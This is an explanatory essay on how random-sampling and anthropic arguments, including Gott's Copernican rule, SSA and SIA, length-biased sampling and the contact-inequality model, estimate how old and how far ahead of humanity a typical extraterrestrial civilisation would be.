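# How old is a typical civilisation? Random-sampling arguments about when civilisations arise and how far ahead of us they are

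## The question and the ways of picking a civilisation at random

Astronomers and philosophers use random-sampling arguments to try to estimate how old a typical extraterrestrial civilisation is and how far ahead of humanity it would be. A civilisation here means any society or intelligence whose technology someone could in principle detect from another star. The question matters in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because the answer affects what first contact would be like. It also arises in anthropic reasoning, the study of how to draw conclusions from evidence that people can have only if they exist in the right place to observe it. Because we know of no civilisation but our own, both groups rely on an assumption instead of data. They treat humanity, the present moment, or the civilisation that might one day contact us as if it had been picked at random.

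The usual answer is that other civilisations would be much older than ours. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) argues that humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation that exists alongside us has probably been around far longer. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) retells a similar argument by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Two civilisations are unlikely to be at the same technological level, so another one would be either far behind us or far ahead, and we would never detect one that was far behind.

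Both arguments assume that civilisations last, and neither shows that they do. If every civilisation destroyed itself within 200 years of building its first radio, none could be more than about a century ahead of us, however old the galaxy is, and one halfway through its run would be about our age. Our short radio age implies that we are new to this, but to conclude that others are not, we would have to know how long they survive. The guesses that Kipping and colleagues collect range from a few hundred years to billions.

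The only civilisation we know of is our own, and it is still going, so all we know about its lifetime is that it is at least as long as its age so far. We therefore can't estimate the average lifetime in the ordinary way, by fitting a curve to a list of dead civilisations and their lifetimes.

We also did not pick our own case from a set of candidates. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate the problem with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportion. If somebody draws one ball and it is white, you can reasonably guess that white balls are common. But suppose you were asleep while somebody drew ball after ball, with instructions to wake you at the first white one. You would wake to a white ball whether white balls made up most of the urn or a millionth of it, so you would learn only that the urn held at least one. Balbi and Lingam are writing about how common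 life is. Humans are in the sleeper's position on that question because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without life.

More data of the same kind would not help. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, and we would learn nothing about how easily it evolves. Age is somewhat more informative, because a species can be young or old when it asks the question. But how much we can learn from a single case still depends on how that case was selected.

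### Lifetime, age, date of origin and head start

"Older" can refer to several quantities. A civilisation's lifetime, L, is the total time from its start to its end. Its age, A, is the time it has existed so far, so A is never larger than L. Its date of origin is when it started in the history of the universe. Its head start is its age minus ours, with both ages measured from the same stage, such as the first radio technology. If the head start is negative, we are ahead.

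An early origin gives a civilisation a large head start on us only if the civilisation has lasted until today. One that built its first radio two billion years ago and died out 10,000 years later has a very early date of origin but no age today, because it no longer exists. A civilisation that built its first radio 5,000 years ago and will last another million years began much later, yet it has a head start of 4,900 years on us.

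The phrase "same stage" matters because humanity has several ages. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, gives round figures of 100 years for radio broadcasting, 10,000 for agriculture and 100,000 for behaviourally modern humans; the species goes back 200,000 years or more. Kipping and colleagues point out that even the age of our detectable technology is unclear, since an advanced enough observer might have noticed our settlements or polluted air before we sent any radio signals. Different starting points can give quite different leads. A civilisation that began farming 12,000 years ago and built its first radio 5,000 years ago would be 2,000 years ahead of us counted from farming and 4,900 years ahead counted from radio.

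A civilisation that arose before ours is also not necessarily more capable. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes technological maturity as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. This definition doesn't depend on age. A civilisation might reach maturity a few centuries after its first radio, or survive for a million years without reaching it.

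The universe is old enough for other civilisations to have a large head start on us. It is 13.8 billion years old, and *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) puts the age of the Earth at 4.5 billion years, so more than nine billion years passed before our planet existed. Civilisations have far more time to arise after us, because red dwarfs, which are smaller, dimmer and more numerous than stars like the Sun, also live longer, and the smallest will shine for trillions of years.

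There was time for earlier civilisations to arise, but that is not evidence that any did. Lacki asks what an alien would have found on visiting the Earth at a random point in its past. With his round figures, the chance of landing in the age of radio is about 1 in 45 million, and the chance of landing in the age of agriculture is about 1 in 450,000. Even the era of complex plants and animals covers only about an eighth of the planet's history, so the visitor would usually miss that too. If other planets are like ours, civilisations on neighbouring stars could easily arise a billion years apart.

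### Four random picks

When someone calls a civilisation "typical" or "random", they could mean any of four procedures.

1. Pick a random civilisation among all that ever live. Each counts once, whether it lasts a century or a billion years, and the draw includes the extinct ones and those that have yet to begin.
2. Pick a random civilisation among those existing now. Only the living are in the draw, and it is from the living that we would hear. (For a civilisation 1,000 light years away, "now" has to mean the moment its signal left, a thousand years ago.)
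3. Pick a random observer. Each individual counts once, so a civilisation with a trillion inhabitants gets a thousand times the weight of one with a billion.
4. Pick a random moment. This can be a moment in the life of one civilisation, which is the pick behind the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for estimating a total lifetime from a present age, or it can be a moment in the whole history of a planet or of the universe.

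Kipping and colleagues use an old forest to illustrate the difference between picking from all the civilisations that ever live and picking from those that exist now. Trees that reach a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that will ever grow there but 10% of those standing when someone visits, because a tree that lives longer is standing at more of the times a visitor might come.

The other ways of picking can give answers that differ just as much. Suppose a galaxy has two kinds of civilisation, which start equally often and whose individuals live equally long. The crowded kind lasts 1,000 years and has ten billion inhabitants at any time. The sparse kind lasts 100,000 years and has ten million.

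- Among all civilisations that ever live, a random pick is as likely to be crowded as sparse.
- Among those existing at a given moment, there are on average a hundred sparse ones for every crowded one, since each stays around a hundred times as long.
- A random observer is ten times as likely to belong to a crowded civilisation, because ten billion people for 1,000 years is ten times as much living as ten million people for 100,000.
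- A random moment in the galaxy's history might coincide with both kinds, with one, or with nobody at all if civilisations are rare.

The age of a typical civilisation in this galaxy depends on how we pick it. If we pick from the civilisations now living, we will almost certainly get a sparse one, and on average it will be 50,000 years old. If we pick an observer, they will probably belong to a crowded civilisation about 500 years old. Both answers are correct, and the difference between them does not come from missing data. Picking from all the civilisations that ever live gives a lifetime rather than an age, so we would still have to say at what point in that lifetime we are looking.

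The methods also differ in which civilisation is drawn at random. In an argument about contact, it is usually the other civilisation, and humanity is the observer outside the draw. In an argument about observers, we are the random draw, and we learn about other civilisations by asking which populations would make our own position unsurprising. Combining the two requires care. If humanity and the other civilisation were both random picks from the civilisations existing now, each would be equally likely to be the older one, before considering any evidence about their ages.

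### Treating ourselves as a sample

Philosophers have worked out the method of picking observers in the most detail, and Bostrom's formulation is the standard one. His self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from. Because the rule covers only actual observers, you first use ordinary probabilities to decide which world you might be in, and only then treat yourself as a random pick from the people who exist in that world (*Anthropic decision theory*, 2011).

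Bostrom's simplest example, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, has a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and no prisoner can see which kind he is in. Each should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and if they all bet on blue, ninety of them win. This holds even if nobody shuffled the prisoners and they have been in their cells since birth, because the rule only describes how confident to be given what they know.

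The pool for a random draw can include observers who live at different times. In an example Bostrom takes from the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 people receive one several centuries later. If you get an emerald and do not know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one.

Bostrom's strong self-sampling assumption samples from observer-moments, which are brief slices of observers' lives, instead of from whole observers. The chapter *Observation Selection Theory* describes a man with no lasting memory, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. Whenever he wonders where he is, he should assign a probability of two thirds to being in the first room. Long-lived observers therefore count for more than short-lived ones, because their lives contain more moments.

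The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis about which world you are in by the number of observers in your situation who would exist if it were true. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world, creating one person on tails and two on heads. Each person wakes in the dark, knowing this setup but not how the coin landed. If you are one of them, SSA on its own leaves the probability of heads at one half, while SIA raises it to two thirds, because there are twice as many people you could be under heads.

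Then the lights come on and you find that your beard is black. On tails you were certain to see that, and on heads, by SSA, you had a one in two chance of seeing it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives heads a probability of

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

| | Probability of heads in the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 |

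In the question of age, "heads" corresponds to a universe in which civilisations commonly grow old and populous, and the black beard corresponds to discovering that one lives in a young civilisation. Under SSA alone, that discovery is evidence against such a universe. Adding SIA offsets this, because SIA gives more weight to universes with more observers. Bostrom rejects SIA, while others regard it as the natural way to avoid SSA's stranger results.

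The choice of reference class matters when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose heads in the coin example puts a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man, and you again find yourself in the first room. The probability of heads now stays at one half instead of falling to a third, because you could not have been a rock. The answer therefore depends on what heads would put in a room you know you are not in. A man clearly belongs in the class and a rock clearly does not, but Bostrom lists several borderline cases, including chimpanzees, Neanderthals, superintelligent computers and people who have never heard of this kind of reasoning.

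There is no agreement on how wide the reference class should be. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, notes that it might be as wide as all sentient beings or as narrow as people exactly identical to your current self. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* contains a short proof that the choice stops mattering if one accepts SSA and SIA together, provided the class includes everybody who could have observed what you have observed. SIA multiplies by the class size and SSA divides by it, so the two cancel. Anyone who uses SSA alone still has to choose a class.

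We can also apply SSA to whole civilisations instead of individuals, and the choice of set can then determine whether our youth is evidence about how many ancient civilisations there are. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes this version, in which humanity is a random draw from a set of civilisations, and mentions one set from earlier work: civilisations at the human stage, in galaxies that ambitious life has not yet filled. That set excludes ancient civilisations, so our youth cannot be evidence about their number. It can be if the set includes all civilisations at every stage, and then the more ancient civilisations a theory predicts, the more surprising our position is under that theory.

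## Estimating a total lifetime from a present age

The only civilisation whose age we know is our own, and we can estimate its total lifetime from that age if we treat the present as a random moment in that lifetime. Gott thought of doing this in 1969, as a tourist at the Berlin Wall. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes his account. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott had no reason to think that his visit fell at a special point in its history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of seeing it somewhere in the middle half of its life. The Wall would then have 24 years left if he was at the start of that middle half, and two years and eight months if he was at the end. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

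### Gott's rule

Gott published the general version in *Nature* in 1993. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) explains it again and reports how well it has worked. His premise, which he calls the Copernican principle, is that our position is not special. Let F = A/L be the fraction of a lifetime L that has passed at age A.

1. If the present is not a special moment, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
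2. There is then a 95% chance that F lies between 1/40 and 39/40, because that range leaves out 2.5% at each end.
3. The time remaining is L − A, which equals A × (1/F − 1). If F is 1/40, this comes to 39A, and if F is 39/40, it comes to A/39.
4. So, with 95% confidence, the thing will last for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it has lasted already.

The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. The time remaining is more than k times the age whenever F is less than 1/(1+k), which has probability 1/(1+k). When k is 1, there is an even chance that the time remaining exceeds the age. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) calls this the easiest case to interpret.

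| Counting from | Age so far | Even chance of lasting at least | 95% range for the time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radio | 100 years | 100 more years | 2.6 to 3,900 years |
| First farming | 10,000 years | 10,000 more years | 256 to 390,000 years |
| Origin of the species | 200,000 years | 200,000 more years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |

If we count our civilisation's age from the first radio, it has a one in ten chance of lasting at least 900 more years and about a one in 10,000 chance of lasting at least a million more.

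The rows of the table are consistent only if we could lose radio without dying out. If extinction were the only thing that could end our use of radio, the first row would give a 50% chance that humans die out within a century, and the last row would give 0.05%. The Copernican premise can't settle which row to believe, because the present looks equally unspecial whichever starting date we use.

Gott estimates that our species will last between 205,000 and 8 million years in total, and he finds it sobering that this is similar to the lifetimes of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, Neanderthals lasted 300,000, and mammal species last 2 million on average. But his range is so wide that most mammal species would fall inside it.

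Gott also drew pessimistic conclusions about other civilisations. Science Frontiers' *Already, Now, We Are Forgotten on Those Stellar Shores* (1993) quotes his expectation, from the *Nature* paper, that no civilisation in our galaxy has a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's light, and that none in the observable universe uses the power of a whole galaxy. He thought we were unlikely to colonise the Galaxy because living things usually fall short of their potential. His argument also implies that, if our case is typical, most civilisations that start transmitting radio signals stop within a few thousand years, and few are transmitting at any one time.

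In the 2007 paper he applies the rule to planets instead of years. We were born on the first planet humans have lived on, so by his reasoning there is a 50% chance that humans will settle at least one more. The same formula gives a chance of about 1/n that we ever occupy n planets, or one in a billion for a billion planets.

### The same rule from Bayes' theorem

The derivation above has a gap at step 3. Step 1 gives the probability of an age if we know the lifetime, but we want the probability of a lifetime if we know the age. To get from one to the other, we need Bayes' theorem and a prior, meaning the probabilities we assign to different lifetimes before learning the age. P. Buch pointed this out in a letter to *Nature*, and Gott accepted the Bayesian version.

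Gott explains it with a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in a town of unknown size sees tram number 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many are there? With n trams, the chance of seeing that particular one is 1/n. For a quantity whose rough size you don't know, Jeffreys recommended a prior proportional to 1/n. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/n², which means a 50% chance of 200 trams or more and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more.

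For a civilisation, years take the place of trams:

- Prior: p(L) is proportional to 1/L. Each tenfold range gets the same weight, so a lifetime of 100 to 1,000 years is as likely as one of 1 million to 10 million.
- Likelihood: for a lifetime L, the probability density of any age up to L is 1/L, and of any greater age zero.
- Posterior: p(L | A) = A/L² for lifetimes of at least A, and zero for shorter ones.

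The posterior probability that L is more than (1+k)A is 1/(1+k), which is Gott's rule again. With 100 years of radio, 90% of the probability falls on total lifetimes of 100 to 1,000 years, 9% on 1,000 to 10,000 and 0.9% on 10,000 to 100,000. The prior gave those three ranges equal weight, so the strong shift towards short lifetimes comes from the age.

Buch objected to Jeffreys's prior because its probabilities add up to infinity. Gott replied that the posterior still adds up to one, and Caves, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else, thinks he is right on this point. The best argument for the prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If you have no idea of the time scale, learning that a clock counts years and not minutes should leave the numbers in your forecast unchanged, and only the 1/L prior has this property. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, who mostly defend Gott,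 accept Jaynes's result in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006) but doubt that we are often so ignorant. We know, for example, that the Sun won't shine forever, so we should assign zero probability to anything on Earth lasting beyond some limit.

The assumed time scale can change the estimate a lot. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so by Gott's rule it had an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves instead assumed that institutions turn over on roughly the scale of a human lifetime, used a constant death rate of one in 60 per year, and got a 13% chance.

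### The Noonday argument

In a parable by Lacki, a teacher takes Gott's premise but excludes the middle of history instead of its ends. The teacher argues that Copernicus taught that we are not at the centre, so we can be 95% sure that we are not close to the halfway point. The teacher counts births, but the argument works just as well with years. If F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 95% chance that it lies outside the range from 0.475 to 0.525. With 100 years of radio behind us, we could then be 95% sure that the time remaining is not between 90 and 111 years, which would allow radio to end tomorrow or last forever.

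This follows from the premise as validly as Gott's range does. Lacki points out that you could build the same kind of argument around any other point in history. You could also exclude only the possibility that we are in the last 5% of radio's lifetime, and then you would be 95% confident that radio will last at least another five years, with no upper limit. So a 95% range that excludes long futures isn't by itself a reason to think they are unlikely.

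The Bayesian version is harder to dismiss. Its posterior correctly gives the Noonday range a probability of 5%, and it makes very long lifetimes improbable whichever intervals one chooses. Long lifetimes are improbable because of the 1/L likelihood: the longer a lifetime is, the smaller the chance of observing any particular age within it, including 100 years. The dispute is about whether that likelihood belongs in the calculation.

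### Plays, presidents and dogs

Gott defends the rule mainly by pointing to its successful predictions. On the day his *Nature* paper came out, he rang the theatres showing the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway and asked how long each had been running. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the limits he had predicted. For the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the 95% range was right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided.

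This success is real but limited. If you look at many things at an unplanned moment, about 95% of them will be in the middle 95% of their lives, so the rule should be right for about 95% of them. It can still be badly wrong about any one. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more, and he served another 2,795. But it also gave him an even chance of leaving office within the next 127 days, which nobody who knew the length of a presidential term would have believed. When Gott used the constitution and the record of earlier presidents, he got a range of 226 to 2,796 days. He agrees that such information gives better forecasts than his rule, but argues that we have no record of earlier civilisations to use.

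In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Gott replied that he didn't do bets and that the rule applied to a dog picked at random, not to the oldest ones. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a second paper with almost the same title, that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

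I would not expect anyone to take Gott's side of that bet, but his reply about random dogs is correct too.

About half the dogs in any mixed-age group will be in the first half of their lives, but a 12-year-old dog won't live to 24. Humanity is like a single dog whose age we know. Caves knows roughly how long dogs live, but we have never seen another civilisation, so we can't tell whether 100 years is early or late in the life of ours.

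### The case for a missing factor

Caves argues that the Bayesian version leaves out a selection effect. Long-lived things are over-represented among those in progress, so when we find a thing in progress we should multiply the prior for its total lifetime L by L. Learning its age then brings in the 1/L likelihood, and the two factors cancel. This leaves the original prior with lifetimes shorter than the present age removed.

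Suppose half of all the radio civilisations that ever live last 1,000 years and the other half last 100,000. A visitor arrives at a random time and finds one whose radio is 100 years old. The 1/L likelihood favours the short-lived kind by 100 to 1, but the visitor was 100 times as likely to find a long-lived one in progress. These two factors cancel, so the odds are even, the same as the split among all the civilisations that ever live.

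On this analysis, Gott's forecasts need a prior on total lifetime L proportional to 1/L², taken over everything that ever exists. Caves accepts that prior when nobody can identify any time scale, and says Gott's rule is then the best bet. Using Jeffreys's 1/L prior instead gives a posterior that adds up to infinity, so it yields no forecast.

Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's prior may already describe the things that exist now, in which case it already allows for long-lived things being more likely to exist now. If civilisations start at a steady rate, a 1/L prior over existing civilisations is equivalent to a 1/L² prior over all that ever live. The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which set of civilisations we should claim to be ignorant about, and Monton and Kierland concede that either choice is rationally permissible. They add that Caves's factor of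 L assumes that starting times are spread evenly over time. If every civilisation in the set existed now, the factor would disappear.

In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) objected that Gott assumes without justification that humanity won't last forever, and called his argument self-refuting. In 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought Gott was mostly right, as long as one has no other information.

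### When the rule works

Monton and Kierland's main example is a park full of geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds two, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. One clock reads 10 minutes and the other 10 years. Most people would expect the second geyser to go on for longer, and would be amazed to see it stop while they watched. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003), objects that treating an observation as randomly timed makes an empirical claim, which needs testing like any other. Monton and Kierland answer that someone who followed Sober would have to be equally unsurprised whichever geyser stopped, which they find hard to believe.

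The estimate depends on how the visitor came to be there. If a tour bus brings people to watch a geyser begin, they will see a young geyser whether it will last an hour or many years, so they cannot use its age to estimate how long it will last. Gott makes the same exception for weddings, since the guests come to see the start of the marriage.

An inspector from another star could reasonably use the rule on us if it arrived at a time unrelated to our history and knew nothing about how long civilisations last. Lacki also accepts that this kind of argument can work for an external observer, but denies that it works when people apply it to themselves. We are partly in the position of the wedding guests, because people started asking how long radio civilisations last soon after they built radio telescopes. If most civilisations ask while radio is new to them, the ones asking will usually be young,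 however long they go on to last.

### From our lifetime to other civilisations

We have had radio for a century, so not every civilisation loses it sooner. Our age is also evidence against very high risks. If every radio civilisation had a 3% chance of ending each year, only about one in 20 would reach 100 years. But our age barely distinguishes between low risks. With a risk of one in 1,000 per year, the average lifetime is 1,000 years and about 90% of civilisations survive their first century. With a risk of one in a million, the average is a million years and nearly all of them do.

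Even if Gott's rule is right about us, it gives a range only for our own lifetime. Gott says we should expect to outlast the median intelligent species because we are among those that exist now.

Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal*, used Gott's formula to estimate how many stars have radio civilisations now. They took 132 years as the age of our radio technology and 4.5 billion years as the time it took to appear. In ten million simulations, they drew our total radio lifetime from the formula and treated the start and end of radio civilisations as random events, with average rates inferred from our case. They estimated that about one Sun-like star in 100 million is transmitting now, and concluded that BLC1, a candidate radio signal from the direction of Alpha Centauri, could not be artificial.

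That conclusion is too strong. One in 100 million is a good reason for suspicion, but a clear enough signal could overcome it. The estimate also uses the median result, while the number of civilisations on the air depends on the average lifetime. Under Gott's rule, an age of 132 years gives a median total lifetime of 264 years but an infinite average. If we cap lifetimes at 5.5 billion years, Siraj and Loeb's figure for how long an Earth-like planet stays habitable, the average is about 2,300 years. Most of that comes from rare, very long lifetimes, which our own age gives us the least information about.

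Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *Intelligent Responses to Our Technological Signals Will Not Arrive In Fewer Than Three Millennia*, use the same method to estimate when we might get a reply to our own broadcasts. Our first signals have travelled 132 light years, so a reply could have reached us by now only from within 66 light years. As time passes, our signals reach more stars, and our own survival would raise the estimate of how long other civilisations last. If every civilisation that hears us answers, the expected number of replies reaches about one after 2,600 years at the optimistic 95% limit and after 9,200 years at the median. The paper's figure captions swap these two labels, but the text must be right, because the expected number grows with time. If the reply came by probe at a tenth of the speed of light, the corresponding waits would be 8,100 and 29,000 years.

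Siraj and Loeb call these waits strong lower limits because they made generous assumptions about how common life is, but their assumption about lifetimes is much less generous. By their star counts, we could expect the first reply within roughly a thousand years if radio civilisations typically kept transmitting for a million years.

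## Why long-lived civilisations dominate at any given moment

Gott's rule estimates how long a civilisation will last from its present age. To estimate how old another civilisation would be if we found it, we need the ages of the civilisations that exist when we look. Long-lived civilisations are overrepresented among these compared with all the civilisations that ever live, as Caves pointed out about anything we find in progress. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

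Even fairly ordinary differences in lifetime produce a large bias. In the old forest that Kipping and colleagues describe, suppose that the 1% of trees that reach a thousand years live 1,100 years on average and the others live 100. Of every 100 seedlings, the one long-lived tree will stand for 1,100 years and the other 99 for a combined 9,900. Long-lived trees therefore account for a tenth of the total years of standing, so a visitor who comes at a random time will find that they make up a tenth of the forest, even if the visitor has no preference for old trees.

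### The steady-state formulas

The calculation is simplest in a steady state, where civilisations start at a constant average rate and the mix of lifetimes does not change. Let b be the average number that start each year and p(L) the share of them that last L years.

1. A civilisation with lifetime L exists today only if it started within the last L years.
2. The expected number of existing civilisations with lifetime L is therefore b × p(L) × L.
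3. Adding these up over all lifetimes gives the expected number of existing civilisations, N = b × E[L], where E[L] is the mean lifetime of all civilisations that ever live.
4. Dividing step 2 by step 3, the share of existing civilisations that have lifetime L is L × p(L) / E[L].

Simpson (2015) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the same weighting in *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*. The chance that a civilisation exists at some fixed time is proportional to its lifetime, so our nearest neighbour is more likely to be long-lived.

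Step 3 is the core of the Drake equation, the standard formula for N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy. N can be less than one. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox in terms of the Drake formula* (2020) gives an example in which four civilisations appear over 40 million years and each lasts 2 million. Civilisations exist for 8 of the 40 million years, so N is 0.2, and someone who looks at a random time has a 20% chance of finding one.

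To get from lifetimes to ages, we need one more step. A random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the life of a civilisation that it catches, so a civilisation with lifetime L is on average L/2 years old when someone finds it. Averaging L/2 over the shares in step 4 gives

mean age of existing civilisations = E[L²] / (2 E[L]).

If every civilisation had the same lifetime, the average age of those existing at a given moment would be half that lifetime. Any variation in lifetimes raises the average age above half the mean lifetime, because the average age depends on the square of each lifetime, which gives the longest lifetimes extra weight.

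The same effect applies to waiting for buses. Suppose half the gaps between buses are 5 minutes and half are 25, so the average gap is 15 minutes. If you turn up at a random time, your average wait is nearly 11 minutes rather than 7.5 (half the average gap), because you are five times as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of intervals, where the dart is twice as likely to hit an interval that is twice as long. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) points out that the average wait can be any multiple of the average gap from one half upwards. Likewise, the mean age of existing civilisations can be any multiple, from one half upwards, of the mean lifetime of all civilisations.

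### A galaxy where 99% die young

Suppose 1,000 civilisations start in our galaxy every million years. Of these, 990 last 1,000 years and 10 last 10 million years.

- Short-lived civilisations start at a rate of 990 per million years and last 1,000 years, so on average 0.99 of them exist at any time.
- Long-lived civilisations start at a rate of 10 per million years and last 10 million years, so on average 100 of them exist at any time.
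- The mean lifetime of all civilisations is (990 × 1,000 + 10 × 10,000,000) / 1,000 = 100,990 years.
- The mean of L² is almost exactly 10¹², so the mean age of existing civilisations is 10¹² / (2 × 100,990), or about 4.95 million years.

In this example galaxy, 99% of civilisations die after 1,000 years and the rest last 10 million, yet about 99% of those existing at any time are the long-lived kind. So even if most civilisations destroy themselves quickly, it does not follow that one we meet will be young.

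Very few existing civilisations would be younger than ours. On average, only 0.1 of the roughly 101 would have started using radio in the last 100 years. More generally, in a steady state, the share of existing civilisations younger than us can't exceed our age, about 100 years of radio, divided by the mean lifetime. So if the mean lifetime is more than 200 years, most existing civilisations are older than us, and a few long-lived ones can raise the mean that far.

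Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, made a similar estimate using real guesses instead of invented numbers. He supposed that one technical civilisation starts in the galaxy every ten years and either destroys itself within about 100 years or survives for more than 100 million. He thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent survive, took 10 million years as the mean lifetime, and arrived at a million existing civilisations. By his figures, over 90% of the civilisations that ever start would be short-lived, but no more than about ten of the million existing ones would be. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share that survives. If no civilisation got through its first century, fewer than ten would exist.

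People who know the formula for N can also miss this bias. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, assumed 2 billion habitable planets, each with one technological period of 100,000 years at some point in the last 5 billion. That gives 40,000 technological civilisations today. He also wrote that we are probably about average, with half of all civilisations more advanced than we are. But if technological periods last 100,000 years, only about one in 1,000 existing technological civilisations would be in its first century, as ours is, and half would be more than 50,000 years old.

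### When the bias has not had time to build up

These results assume that civilisations have been starting at the same rate for longer than any of them lasts. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) points out that the bias disappears in the opposite case, when most members of a population live longer than the population has existed. Nearly every civilisation that has started then still exists, so the existing ones are a fair sample of them all.

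In the example, suppose the first civilisations appeared more recently:

| Time since the first civilisations | Short-lived ones existing | Long-lived ones existing | Long-lived share | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 500 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% | 910 years |
| 100,000 years | 0.99 | 1 | 50% | 25,000 years |
| 1 million years | 0.99 | 10 | 91% | 455,000 years |
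| 10 million years or more | 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 4.95 million years |

The lifetimes are the same in every row, but the mean age in the last row is about 10,000 times that in the first. To estimate the mean age, we would therefore need to know when civilisations began to appear as well as how long they last.

The length of the search matters too, in principle. For a search lasting T years, *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* derives a weight of L + T instead of L, because the search also catches civilisations that start during it. A few decades of searching barely changes the weight of civilisations that last thousands of years. If a search could run much longer than any civilisation lasts, all civilisations would have nearly the same weight and the bias would nearly vanish.

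### The contact inequality model

In the examples so far, we chose the lifetimes. Kipping and colleagues tried to infer them from the one fact we have, that humanity has survived until now. Their model measures all times in units of our age, so our age is 1.

1. Lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, so the probability density of a lifetime L is e^(−L/τ)/τ. This means that a civilisation has the same risk of ending in every year of its life.
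2. Humanity has lasted at least as long as its present age. If the mean lifetime is τ, the probability of that is e^(−1/τ).
3. Before taking our survival into account, the probability of each value of τ is proportional to τ^(−1/2), up to a cut-off called τ_max. This limits the average lifetime, and a single civilisation can still last longer.
4. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each τ after taking our survival into account is proportional to τ^(−1/2) × e^(−1/τ).
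5. The chance that we detect a civilisation is proportional to its lifetime.
6. We are equally likely to detect it at any point in its life.

Steps 5 and 6 repeat the steady-state argument. Sagan's remark that two civilisations are unlikely to be at the same stage of development, which the paper sets out to formalise, does not depend on this argument, but it also gives no probabilities.

Kipping and colleagues chose the exponential distribution for its simplicity. They show that it roughly fits the lifetimes of biological families in the fossil record out to 400 million years, and also fits a list of past human civilisations, whose mean lifetime was 336 years. Neither fit is strong evidence about how long societies with radio telescopes last. Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that a civilisation's yearly risk of ending might fall as it gains experience or rise as it invents more dangerous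 technology.

If lifetimes are exponentially distributed, detected civilisations are on average twice as old as the population they come from. Detected civilisations are picked from those existing now, while the population includes every civilisation that ever lives, each viewed at a random point in its life. The ratio would be one if all lifetimes were equal, and it is 98 in the galaxy where 99% die young. Heavier-tailed distributions, which give more weight to very long lifetimes, can make it larger still.

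The paper finds that the most probable value of τ is twice our age, whatever the cut-off. But this value is a poor guide to τ because the probability has such a long tail. If our age is 100 years and the cut-off is 10 billion, the chance that τ is less than ten times our age is under 0.03%. The finding may have contributed to Universe Today's report that a detected civilisation would be about twice as old as our own, which the paper does not claim.

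A detected civilisation is more likely than not to be older than us if τ_max is more than about 2.7 times our age. If we count our age as 100 years of radio, we only have to allow that civilisations might last 270 years on average. Kipping and colleagues see no obvious reason why τ_max couldn't be billions of years, in which case the other civilisation would almost always be older.

They also measured how unequal the ages are, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for wealth. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. They set τ_max to 9.43 times our age, the value at which half of all civilisations would be older than us. The Gini coefficient for the ages of detected civilisations is then 0.57, and the oldest 1% of civilisations account for four times their share of first contacts.

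The Gini coefficient is not very informative here. Any exponential distribution has a coefficient of 0.5, so most of the 0.57 comes from step 1. Raising the cut-off to 1,000 times our age increases the coefficient only to 0.63. A footnote in the paper states that it approaches 1 as the cut-off goes to infinity, but the model's formulas give a limit of about 0.68.

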